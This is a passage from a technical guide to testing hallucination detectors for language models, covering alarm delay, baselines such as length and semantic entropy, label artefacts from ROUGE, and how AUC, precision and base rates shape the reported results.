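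A standard rule for this task, CUSUM, keeps a running total and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Each token adds the logarithm of how much more likely its measurements are in hallucinated text than in sound text, and the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose the threshold is 4 and five tokens contribute −1, −0.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. The total goes 0, 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5, so CUSUM raises the alarm at the fifth token. If the hallucination began at the third, the detection delay is two tokens.

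A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so monitors are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Itkin joins all the responses without hallucinations into one long stream and divides the number of tokens by the number of alarms. This gives $\gamma$, the mean number of tokens between false alarms. A classical result then sets a lower limit on the average delay, which holds approximately when $\gamma$ is large:

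$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

$D$ is the average evidence per hallucinated token, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is about 3.5 for the study's 33 measurements, which cover text statistics, token probabilities and whether the source backs the text. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. This is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes independent tokens and several of the measurements overlap from one token to the next. The limit also applies only to these measurements, so a monitor that reads hidden states would have a different one.

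The table gives results on the RAGTruth test split at one false alarm per 100 tokens. Recall is the share of the 943 hallucinated responses in which the first alarm came at or after the onset.

| Monitor | Delay when it caught the onset | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
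| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest monitor caught the fewest onsets, only 24%, and those may have been the easy ones. The monitors' delays were therefore measured on different sets of responses, so Itkin also calculates the average with each miss counted as a delay of all the tokens that remained after the onset. This raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens, about half the length of a typical response.

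Most of the improvement over the linear model came from scoring single tokens better. Of the 19.3-token improvement, 12.9 came from the decision trees' scores and 4.5 from the running total. The other 1.9 came from the recurrent network's use of context and could be chance. Rescaling the scores doesn't make a monitor faster, because the threshold has to move with them, so a well-calibrated monitor can still be slow to raise an alarm.

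An average interval of 100 tokens between false alarms is also lenient. If a false alarm were equally likely at every token, about 70% of clean 120-token responses would have at least one. To keep that share at 1%, the average interval would have to be about 12,000 tokens.

With so many false alarms, some will follow an onset by chance, and the study counts these as detections. For example, a monitor might ignore the text and sound with a probability of 1% at each token of a 120-token response in which the hallucination starts at token 40. It stays silent until the onset 68% of the time and then sounds before the end in 56% of those cases, so its recall is 38%. Its average delay is 35 tokens for detected onsets and 63 tokens with misses included.

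These figures are close to those of the linear model. The recurrent network's 11.5 tokens are clearly better than 35, so it responds to something in the text, but its recall and its delay with misses included look no better than chance. Real responses vary in length and onset, and real false alarms come in clusters, so the true chance level on RAGTruth, which Itkin doesn't report, may differ. Any test of alarms should include a comparison with random alarms on the same responses, at the same false-alarm interval.

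Some early alarms may be correct, because labellers can miss the first hallucination in a response and record the onset too late. The onset also depends on how it is defined. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace failed agent runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, this fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as the decisive mistake. The two are not meant to match, since the decisive mistake is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. But a test that used the later label would count an alarm at the earlier fault as false.

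### The first token is the easiest to detect

Snel and Oh computed uncertainty measures for the tokens in RAGTruth's responses and grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the hallucinated passage. Entropy distinguished the first token of a passage from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, every measure had an AUC only slightly above 0.5. This pattern makes sense for an invented name, because many surnames may be plausible at the start, but the rest of the name is predictable after the first syllable. The AUC for first tokens varied widely between responses.

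An AUC over all tokens hides this pattern because most hallucinated tokens are not the first in their passage, so a tester should report first tokens separately. The pattern may also explain why accumulating evidence helped so little in Itkin's study, at least where the evidence is uncertainty. If the monitor misses the first token, the next few add almost no evidence. Half of the passages are no longer than six to eight tokens, depending on the model, so an alarm after 11.5 tokens usually comes after the false passage has ended.

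Chakrabarti found something similar for whole claims. With four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first claim in a run of unsupported ones. A detector based on uncertainty may therefore do better on first errors than its overall results suggest, and worse on the errors that follow.

### Whether one error leads to another

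A hazard model of the first error leaves out every claim after it. If one error makes further errors more likely, missing the first does more harm than missing a single isolated false claim. Chakrabarti compared neighbouring claims in long responses by the Qwen3 models, using labels from Claude and a web search. The main analysis uses only "mixed" responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

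| Model size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio, mixed responses | Ratio, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

Whether larger models accumulate errors faster, as Chakrabarti concludes, depends on the measure. The ratio rises with size partly because its denominator falls, and for the smallest model it could not have exceeded 1.35 (1 / 0.74). The difference is 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for the others. The odds ratio is 1.4 for the smallest model and between 2.3 and 2.5 for the others. Both increase from the smallest model to the next, but there is little sign of an increase after that.

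Topic difficulty could produce a high ratio even if no claim affected another. In the earlier example, 2% of claims are false in half of the responses and 40% in the other half, and each claim is false independently of the others in its response. A claim is then false 38% of the time after a false claim and 16% after a sound one, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio is high because a false claim is a sign that the subject is probably obscure, and claims about obscure subjects are more often false.

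Restricting the analysis to mixed responses removes the extremes, but a response with one false claim in ten and a response with nine in ten are both mixed, so some of the difference in difficulty remains. The restriction also creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose every response has three claims, and each is false with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The eight equally likely patterns contain 16 neighbouring pairs, four of each kind:

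| Pair | All eight patterns | Mixed patterns only |
|---|---|---|
| false, then false | 4 | 2 |
| false, then sound | 4 | 4 |
| sound, then false | 4 | 4 |
| sound, then sound | 4 | 2 |

Dropping the all-false and all-sound patterns removes two pairs of consecutive false claims and two pairs of consecutive sound claims. In the remaining patterns, the second claim is false in 2 of the 6 pairs that start with a false claim and in 4 of the 6 that start with a sound one. The ratio of these two rates is 0.5, but the correct value is 1. The bias shrinks as responses get longer. If 30% of claims are false, the ratio is 0.75 with five claims per response and 0.96 with ten.

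Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, describe a related bias in studies of whether basketball players score in streaks. If someone flips a fair coin three times and records the share of heads among the flips that follow a head, the expected share is 5/12, not 1/2. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias in the data from a well-known study that had found no streaks, and found clear evidence of them. Pooling the flips from many sequences removes the bias in their setting, but pooling doesn't help with mixed responses, because the missing pairs are still missing however many responses there are.

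The ratios of 1.08 to 1.71 therefore have one upward and one downward bias, both of unknown size. A better method compares the real ratio with those obtained by shuffling the labels within each response many times. Miller and Sanjurjo show that if $m$ of $n$ claims are false and the order is random, a claim that follows a false one is false with probability $(m-1)/(n-1)$, because one false claim has already been used. With three false claims in ten, that is 22%, compared with 33% after a sound claim. If the real ratio is clearly above the shuffled ones, the order matters, and neither topic difficulty nor the restriction can explain the difference.

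A high ratio after shuffling could still have other causes. Errors may become more common towards the end of a response. Chakrabarti estimates that the share of unsupported claims by the 8B model rises from 21% at the start to about 42% at the end, so the analysis should take position into account. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and a claim extractor may also split one invented award into two neighbouring false claims, or the verifier may be wrong about two neighbouring claims for the same reason.

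Chakrabarti ruled out one explanation, the randomness of sampling. On 32 prompts, the ratio stayed above 1 when the models always chose the most probable token. In another experiment, after the first error, the text generator avoided tokens to which it and a stronger model assigned unusually different probabilities. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%, so the topic alone doesn't determine later errors. But the first false claim stayed in the text, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that claim. A tester could measure it by correcting the claim, letting the model continue from both the original and corrected versions, and comparing the errors that follow. Amit and colleagues found such an effect in edited DNA sequences, but its size for factual claims is still uncertain.

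### Checklist for scoring hazard estimates

1. Define the onset and the unit (token or claim) in advance, and state whether the model may read the current claim or only earlier ones.
2. Keep only the rows up to the first error. Report how many responses had an error, ended without one or hit a length limit.
3. Use probe scores from responses that the probe was not trained on, and test on new subjects.
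4. Compare the model with one that knows only the position in the response. The average log loss over the test rows is a suitable score, because it is the quantity that the fitting minimises.
5. Compare expected and observed first errors by predicted hazard and by position, then check the forecasts for whole responses at several lengths.
6. For alarms, give the mean number of tokens between false alarms and the share of clean responses with at least one.
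7. Give recall, the delay for caught onsets and the delay with misses included. Count alarms before the onset separately, and put the results of random alarms next to all of these figures.
8. Resample whole responses, not tokens or claims, when computing margins of error. If several responses share a subject, resample subjects.
9. If the monitor keeps running after the first error, score later errors separately, for example by the average number of missed hallucinations per response.

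## Baselines and shortcuts a detector has to beat

A detector with an AUC of 0.75 may have learned which claims are false, or it may only flag long answers and obscure subjects. Testers can check by scoring simpler methods on the same claims. The table lists the usual baselines, ordered roughly by how much computation they need.

| Baseline | What it uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of hallucinated claims | The scores carry some information |
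| Length and position | Token counts and the claim's place in the response | The detector does more than flag long or late text |
| Text-only classifier | The words of the question or claim | The detector uses more than topic and wording |
| Token probability and entropy | Numbers from the original run | The detector adds to the model's plain uncertainty |
| First-token entropy | One token from the original run | The detector adds to the uncertainty at the start of the answer |
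| The model's own verdict | One more question to the model | The detector adds to what a user could learn by asking |
| Semantic entropy and other sampling methods | Five or more extra answers | The detector adds to what repeated answers reveal |
| Verifier with search | Outside evidence | The detector can stand in for looking things up |

### The base rate

A method that flags everything has a recall of 1, an AUC of 0.5 and a precision equal to the base rate $\pi$. Its F1 is therefore $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which can seem good. On RAGTruth's test split, where 35% of responses contain a hallucination, this F1 is 0.52.

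*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.518 on that split for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's tokens were. Flagging every response would give the same score. Perplexity's AUC was 0.63, so it carried some information, but the threshold was badly placed to use it, having been set on validation data pooled over ten kinds of task. The paper's own detector, also called HALT, is a small network that reads the top 20 token probabilities at each step. It beat perplexity by 0.66 to 0.26 in macro F1, but much of that gap comes from the threshold. In AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, it led by only 0.71 to 0.63.

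### Length, position and word-overlap labels

Hallucinated answers are often longer than correct ones, so a token count can serve as a detector. A claim's position in the response is just as easy to compute. Chakrabarti estimated that the share of unsupported claims from the 8B Qwen model rose from 21% to 42% over a response. If that rise was steady, scoring claims by position alone would give an AUC of about 0.58.

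Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, show how far length can distort a test. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and each answer got two labels. One came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that many tests of detectors have used. If the answer has $n$ words, the reference has $r$, and $m$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed), then

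$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2m}{n+r}$$

Answers below 0.3 counted as hallucinated. The other label was GPT-4o-mini's verdict on whether the answer was correct, given the reference.

For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer was "1813". The model gave that year in a correct 12-word sentence, which failed with a ROUGE score of 2/13, or 0.15. Against a one-word reference, no answer longer than five words can pass. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes. On NQ-Open, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%.

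Changing the labels changed the results for detectors. These are AUCs for the same Mistral answers.

| Method | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore (spread of hidden states across sampled answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Janiak and colleagues report that AUC fell by 45.9% for perplexity and 30.4% for Eigenscore, but they divide each fall by the lower AUC. As shares of the original AUC, the falls are 31% and 23%. With ROUGE labels, the token count beat every detector in the study on these answers. This was an extreme case, and for Llama on TriviaQA, the AUC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels.

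To decide which labels to trust, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers, with a kappa of 0.80. Against their labels, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.74 and ROUGE had 0.40, and both had a recall of 0.96. The paper describes the sample as answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, but they can't have disagreed on all 200, because exactly one of them would then catch each hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1. Since the mix of agreements and disagreements is unclear, 0.40 is not an estimate of ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers. The finding that GPT-4o-mini does better than ROUGE is more secure, because Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and also found that model judges agreed with people better than word overlap did.

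Length remained useful even with GPT-4o-mini's labels. The next table averages AUC over the three question sets, with five example answers in the prompt.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

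For each model, some length rule matched Eigenscore, but the rule varied by model, and semantic entropy beat them all. Refusals may explain part of the length rules' success, because the study counts them as hallucinations and a length rule can pick them out if they have a typical length. With this prompt, Llama refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions and 22% of the SQuAD ones. Length was a weaker signal on HALT's test data, where it had an AUC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT.

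### How length enters both the label and the score

Some uncertainty scores depend on length by construction. The probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, although the model was equally sure of each word. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging:

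$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i\Big)$$

It is 1.11 for both answers.

With ROUGE labels, a long, correct answer gets both the label "hallucinated" and a high uncertainty score, which counts as a success for the detector. Santilli and colleagues found this shared error, which can change the ranking of detectors because its size differs between them.

Dividing a score by length does not always remove the effect of length. Janiak and colleagues found that perplexity still correlated with length at 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral, while Eigenscore's correlations were 0.83 and 0.89. They also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no facts, and after four repetitions an AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

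The recall part of ROUGE-L, $m/r$, doesn't depend on the answer's length, but an answer that lists several wrong candidates next to the right one still passes. A model judge that people have checked is the better choice. Labels and scores can also share factors other than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words, which may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference.

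### A classifier that has only the text

Wording and topic can predict a label without any information about the facts stored in the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this effect for short questions. A sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters received only the question, and a classifier used the encoder's output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. An encoder that small stores few facts, so it captures little beyond a question's subject and form. The table compares the classifier's AUC on the ParaRel question set with that of a probe on Llama's hidden states.

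| Split of ParaRel | Question only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Training and test questions from different domains | 0.58 | 0.70 |

On the original split, a tester who saw only the probe's 0.89 would have greatly overestimated how much it drew on Llama's internal state. The probe's lead was larger on the second split, at 0.13, so it did use some information beyond the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo attribute this lead to the model's own state. That assumes the contributions of the question and the model's state add up, which is not generally true of AUCs.

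The form of a question can also help predict whether a model's answer is correct. HotpotQA contains yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Removing them lowered the AUC of a question-only detector from 0.68 to 0.55.

For claims, the equivalent baseline is a small text classifier trained on the same labelled claims as the detector. Shapiro and colleagues tested this kind of baseline on whole responses. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the text classifier had a macro F1 of 0.56. The detector, HALT, scored 0.63 with Llama's token probabilities but 0.56 with Qwen's, a version they tuned less. The evidence that token probabilities add information beyond the text therefore comes mostly from one model.

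### Token probability, entropy and the first token

A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate perplexity and average entropy with almost no extra computation. To score a single claim, the tester uses only the tokens in the part of the response that states it.

These baselines are hard to beat by much. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on 80 combinations of a model and a question set. The paper's own score takes the mean and maximum token entropy of an answer, converts each to its percentile among the token entropies of a reference set, and takes the geometric mean of the two percentiles. For example, percentiles of 0.60 and 0.99 give a score of 0.77. The score had an average rank of 6.3, compared with 6.2 for the best method. It did not differ significantly from semantic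 entropy, which needs several answers to the same question, and it beat answer length in 85% of the combinations.

For Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the new score stayed within about 0.02 of plain perplexity on all eight question sets, so perplexity alone would have given much the same results. The reference set was also the same 500 answers used for testing, but this probably had little effect because the main version of the score uses no labels from them.

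For short answers, a single token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the first token that carries content, skipping openings such as "Answer:". They compute the entropy $H$ over its 100 most probable candidates and define confidence as

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

If one candidate has all the probability, $\varphi$ is 1. If two candidates split it evenly, $\varphi$ is 1 − 0.69/4.61 = 0.85. The table shows average AUCs for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each set.

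| Method | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| Share of ten samples that agree with the answer in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |

First-token confidence's lead over sampling was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so it is fair to describe it as equally good while requiring one eleventh as much generation. Adding the sampling score to first-token confidence raised AUC by only 0.02 on average.

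Gabriel and Wang tested only short answers. In a long response, a claim often starts with "She" or "The", so the tester would have to use the first token of the name or date instead. Snel and Oh's results on RAGTruth suggest this could work, since entropy was informative mainly at the first token of a hallucinated passage.

### The model's own verdict

A tester can ask the model for its confidence in a claim, from 0 to 100, as Gabriel and Wang did. In another method, called P(True), the tester asks the model whether the claim is true and uses the probability it gives to the token "True". Neither method needs labelled examples.

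Stated confidence did badly on short questions but is a stronger baseline on claims. In the transfer tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts beat a linear probe, and GPT-4.1's beat every probe. A tester should therefore ask both the model that wrote the text and the strongest model the budget allows for a verdict on each claim. A detector that performs worse than asking a model directly needs some other advantage, such as speed.

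### Semantic entropy and other sampling methods

To see how semantic entropy works step by step, suppose the question is where a certain chemist was born.

1. The model answers ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Six answers name Lyon, three name Paris and one names Marseille.
2. An entailment model compares pairs of answers and groups those that imply each other. The Lyon answers come in three wordings, such as "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon", but form one group.
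3. Each group gets a probability. In the simplest version this is its share of the answers: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. The entropy over the groups is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90.

Without the grouping, the three wordings of Lyon, each used in two answers, would count as three different answers, and the entropy would be 1.56. Some of that entropy would reflect phrasing rather than doubt about the city. Another version of step 3 sums the probabilities of the answers in each group, so answer length can affect the result.

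Farquhar and colleagues split a long response into claims, write a question that each claim answers individually, and apply the same steps to each question. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues compared this approach with others that need only text. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote biographies and descriptions of subjects in science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

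The simplest method generated ten more responses to the original prompt, used an entailment model to estimate the probability that each response supports the claim, and averaged these probabilities. A second family of methods linked claims to the responses that support them and scored each claim by how central it was in this network. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models for the best method in each family. The last column shows the number of extra language model calls for a response with 25 claims.

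| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in other responses | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Network of claims and responses | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| A question for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The family that needs the least compute was within 0.01 of the best in every case. Five extra responses worked about as well as ten. Stated confidence ranked between the first two families and the third.

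Writing a question for each claim works poorly when the claim is very small. One claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was her profession?" has several correct answers, including comedian and writer, so a well-informed model may vary its answer and look uncertain. "Was she an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with larger units, so this comparison doesn't show that semantic entropy fails on long text in general.

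Bouchard and colleagues did not include length or claim-level token probabilities as baselines. Their results therefore show which of the sampling methods is best, but not whether sampling is worth the extra computation when token probabilities are available.

### A verifier with search

The most resource-intensive baseline looks for evidence, and it can have a large advantage over other detectors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about scientists. Models often got these questions wrong even when they could state the relevant facts separately. On the same answers, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.53, the best probe 0.66, and MiniCheck, a small verifier, 0.81 or 0.99 depending on how the study used it.

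MiniCheck received the full profile of each scientist and never had to search, so its scores are closer to an upper bound than to what a working verifier would achieve. A detector that doesn't match a verifier can still be useful if it is fast enough to run on every response and the verifier then checks only the flagged claims. Comparing the two is fair only if the verifier did not also supply the labels.

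### Confident errors

All the baselines based on uncertainty miss the same kind of error. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied it using 20,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on some of these people and asked them about others.

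At $\rho = 0$, several detectors worked well. At $\rho = 0.9$, most failed, including perplexity, entropy and a linear probe. If nearly everyone with a certain surname was born in one city, a model will name that city as confidently for a stranger with the surname as for a person it has learned about. The guess is right about nine times in ten, so the confidence is reasonable on average, but it doesn't show which people are the exceptions. Training the models to say "I don't know" about strangers also became less effective as $\rho$ rose, and models with up to a billion parameters showed the same decline.

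Wang, Dong and colleagues then looked for the effect in existing models, including GPT-5, with factual questions from SimpleQA. They estimated how strongly each question was associated with the model's answer by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both, as a share of those that mention either. Where the association was stronger, the models gave more consistent answers and stated higher confidence. They ran the full set of detectors on two open models, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations. This evidence is less conclusive, because real relationships also make names appear together, and the groups may differ in other ways.

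A tester can check whether a detector relies only on inconsistency between samples by reporting recall separately for hallucinations that the model repeats in every sample. A detector that catches these is using some other signal.

### A detector that only recognises hard topics

Suppose a test has 1,000 claims about obscure people, 500 of them false, and 1,000 claims about famous people, 50 of them false. A detector scores every claim about an obscure person higher than any claim about a famous one, and its scores are random within each group. AUC compares each false claim with each true one, and either claim can be about an obscure or a famous person, so there are four kinds of pair.

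| False claim about | True claim about | Pairs | Chance that the false claim scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| obscure person | obscure person | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | 0.5 |
| obscure person | famous person | 500 × 950 = 475,000 | 1 |
| famous person | obscure person | 50 × 500 = 25,000 | 0 |
| famous person | famous person | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 623,750 / 797,500, or 0.78. Within each group the AUC is 0.5. A pooled AUC of 0.78 would be near the top of the range for biographies in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, but a reader can't use this detector to decide which sentence of a biography to doubt. It would still be useful for deciding which people the model should decline to write about.

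To separate the two abilities, the tester can compare only claims from the same topic. If topic $t$ has $h_t$ hallucinated claims, $s_t$ sound ones and an AUC of $A_t$, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_t h_t s_t A_t}{\sum_t h_t s_t}$$

The within-topic AUC leaves out topics that don't have both correct and hallucinated claims, because they contain no pairs to compare. When each topic is one person, it measures how well the detector ranks claims about the same person. The tester should report it next to the pooled AUC, since the two are useful for different practical questions.

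### Making the comparison fair

The same formula works for length and popularity. The tester sorts claims into groups by token count, or by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and compares claims only within a group. If combining several factors leaves too few claims per group, the tester can instead pair each hallucinated claim with a sound one from the same response that has a similar length and type of content, such as a date with a date. Matching changes the base rate, so the tester has to compute precision on the original, unmatched data.

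Every method should score the same claims. If one method returns no score for some of them, the tester should decide in advance how to handle those claims and report how many there were, because dropping them could make the test easier for that method alone. The tester should also use the same validation data to choose each method's threshold, layer or rule for combining token scores.

Trained detectors also have the advantage of learning from labels, which most baselines don't use. A tester can make the comparison fairer by fitting a logistic regression to length, position, and mean and maximum entropy, using the detector's training claims. This baseline needs to be checked against random guessing. In the HALT study, a logistic regression on summary statistics had a macro F1 of 0.43, below the 0.51 for random guesses weighted by the base rate. A baseline that scores below guessing has a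 problem with its training or threshold, so beating it is little evidence that a detector works.

The tester should report the resources each method needs: the number of model calls and generated tokens per response, the running time on named hardware, and the one-off labelling and training. For sampling methods, results at several sample sizes show how much each extra answer improves accuracy.

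## Ranking, precision and error bars

Even in a fair comparison, the best detector can depend on the measurement used. The earlier ten-claim example is small enough to work out the main measurements by hand. Its three false claims score 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, and its seven true ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70.

AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one false claim and one true claim, in which the false claim scores higher. Here there are 21 pairs. The false claim at 0.90 scores higher than all seven true claims, the one at 0.60 higher than six, and the one at 0.20 higher than three, so the AUC is 16/21, or 0.76. A tied pair would count as half.

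Average precision is the mean of the precisions calculated at each false claim, going down the list from the highest score. The false claims are in first, third and seventh place, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7, which average 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three claims, two of them false, so precision and recall are both 2/3.

| Measurement | Value | Question it answers |
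|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | How often does a random false claim score higher than a random true one? |
| Average precision | 0.70 | How few true claims does a reader meet on the way down the list to each false one? |
| Precision at 0.5 | 0.67 | How likely is a flagged claim to be false? |
| Recall at 0.5 | 0.67 | What share of the false claims does the detector flag? |

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUC treats all ranking mistakes alike, while average precision gives more weight to those near the top. In the example, a false claim at 0.60 ranks just below a true one at 0.70, and a false claim at 0.20 ranks just below a true one at 0.30. Swapping either pair raises AUC to 17/21, or 0.81. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision to 0.81, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.72. Average precision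 therefore suits someone who will check only the most suspicious claims. It is a poor guide when misses do most of the harm, because the misses are the false claims with low scores.

Many papers use average precision for a different reason: positives are rare in their data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall for such data, because the ROC plots used to calculate AUC don't show precision. McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer either measure. Precision matters more when hallucinations are rare, but a tester who knows the threshold can report precision at that threshold instead.

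Average precision also depends on the base rate, so scores from datasets with different base rates aren't directly comparable. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which makes 0.70 a modest result if half the claims are false and a very good one if 5% are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives an example with rare positives in which AUC is 0.95 and average precision only 0.32.

### False alarms and the base rate

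Suppose a detector has a recall $r$ and a false positive rate $f$, and a share $\pi$ of the claims is hallucinated. Out of $N$ claims, it correctly flags $N\pi r$ and wrongly flags $N(1-\pi)f$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 claims and a detector with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, about what the best probe by Obeso and colleagues achieved on long text.

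| Base rate | Hallucinations flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |

The detector's AUC can be the same in every row, because AUC doesn't depend on how many claims of each kind there are. To reach 80% precision at the 5% base rate with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.9%.

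Even a false positive rate of 10% produces three false alarms on average in a response with 30 true claims. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%. In practice they may bunch together, which would leave more responses with none but put more in the others. Prasad and colleagues define false positives per response as a separate measurement, which is worth reporting alongside precision.

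*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the base-rate effect. The researchers trained a detector on peer reviews of scientific papers, using a language model to insert errors into the reviews. On reviews from another conference, also with inserted errors, the detector had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. They also ran it on 1,161 real reviews, of which two experts had marked 20 as containing a hallucination. The detector flagged all 20, but also 252 others, so its precision was 7%.

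The false positive rate also rose, from about 13% (implied by the first set of figures if half of those reviews had errors) to 22%. Even at the original rates, precision on the real reviews would have been only about 10%, so most of the fall comes from the base rate. Claude Opus 4.7 with a prompt found 17 of the 20 and raised three false alarms, a precision of 85%. High precision is therefore possible when errors are rare, but here it required a false positive rate of 0.3%.

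A high base rate, by contrast, raises precision. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a detector with an AUC of only 0.69 has a precision of 85%, even though it flags 30% of the correct answers. Three quarters of the answers are wrong, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 75%. If only 20% were wrong, the same recall (57%) and false positive rate (30%) would give a precision of 32%.

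AUC also averages over false positive rates too high to accept in use. On long responses by Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.71 for both token entropy and semantic entropy, but at a 10% false positive rate, token entropy finds 30% of the hallucinations and semantic entropy finds 39%. On mathematics problems, their probe with adapters had a higher AUC than the linear probe (0.875 compared with 0.864) but lower recall at the same false positive rate (65% compared with 69%).

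### Choosing and fixing the threshold

If the scores are reliable probabilities, the threshold follows from the costs. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. For a claim with probability $p$ of being false, staying silent costs $pC_M$ on average and flagging costs $(1-p)C_F$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the usual reference for this rule. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5. In the ten-claim example, with a false alarm costing 1 and claims at the threshold flagged, the totals are:

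| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

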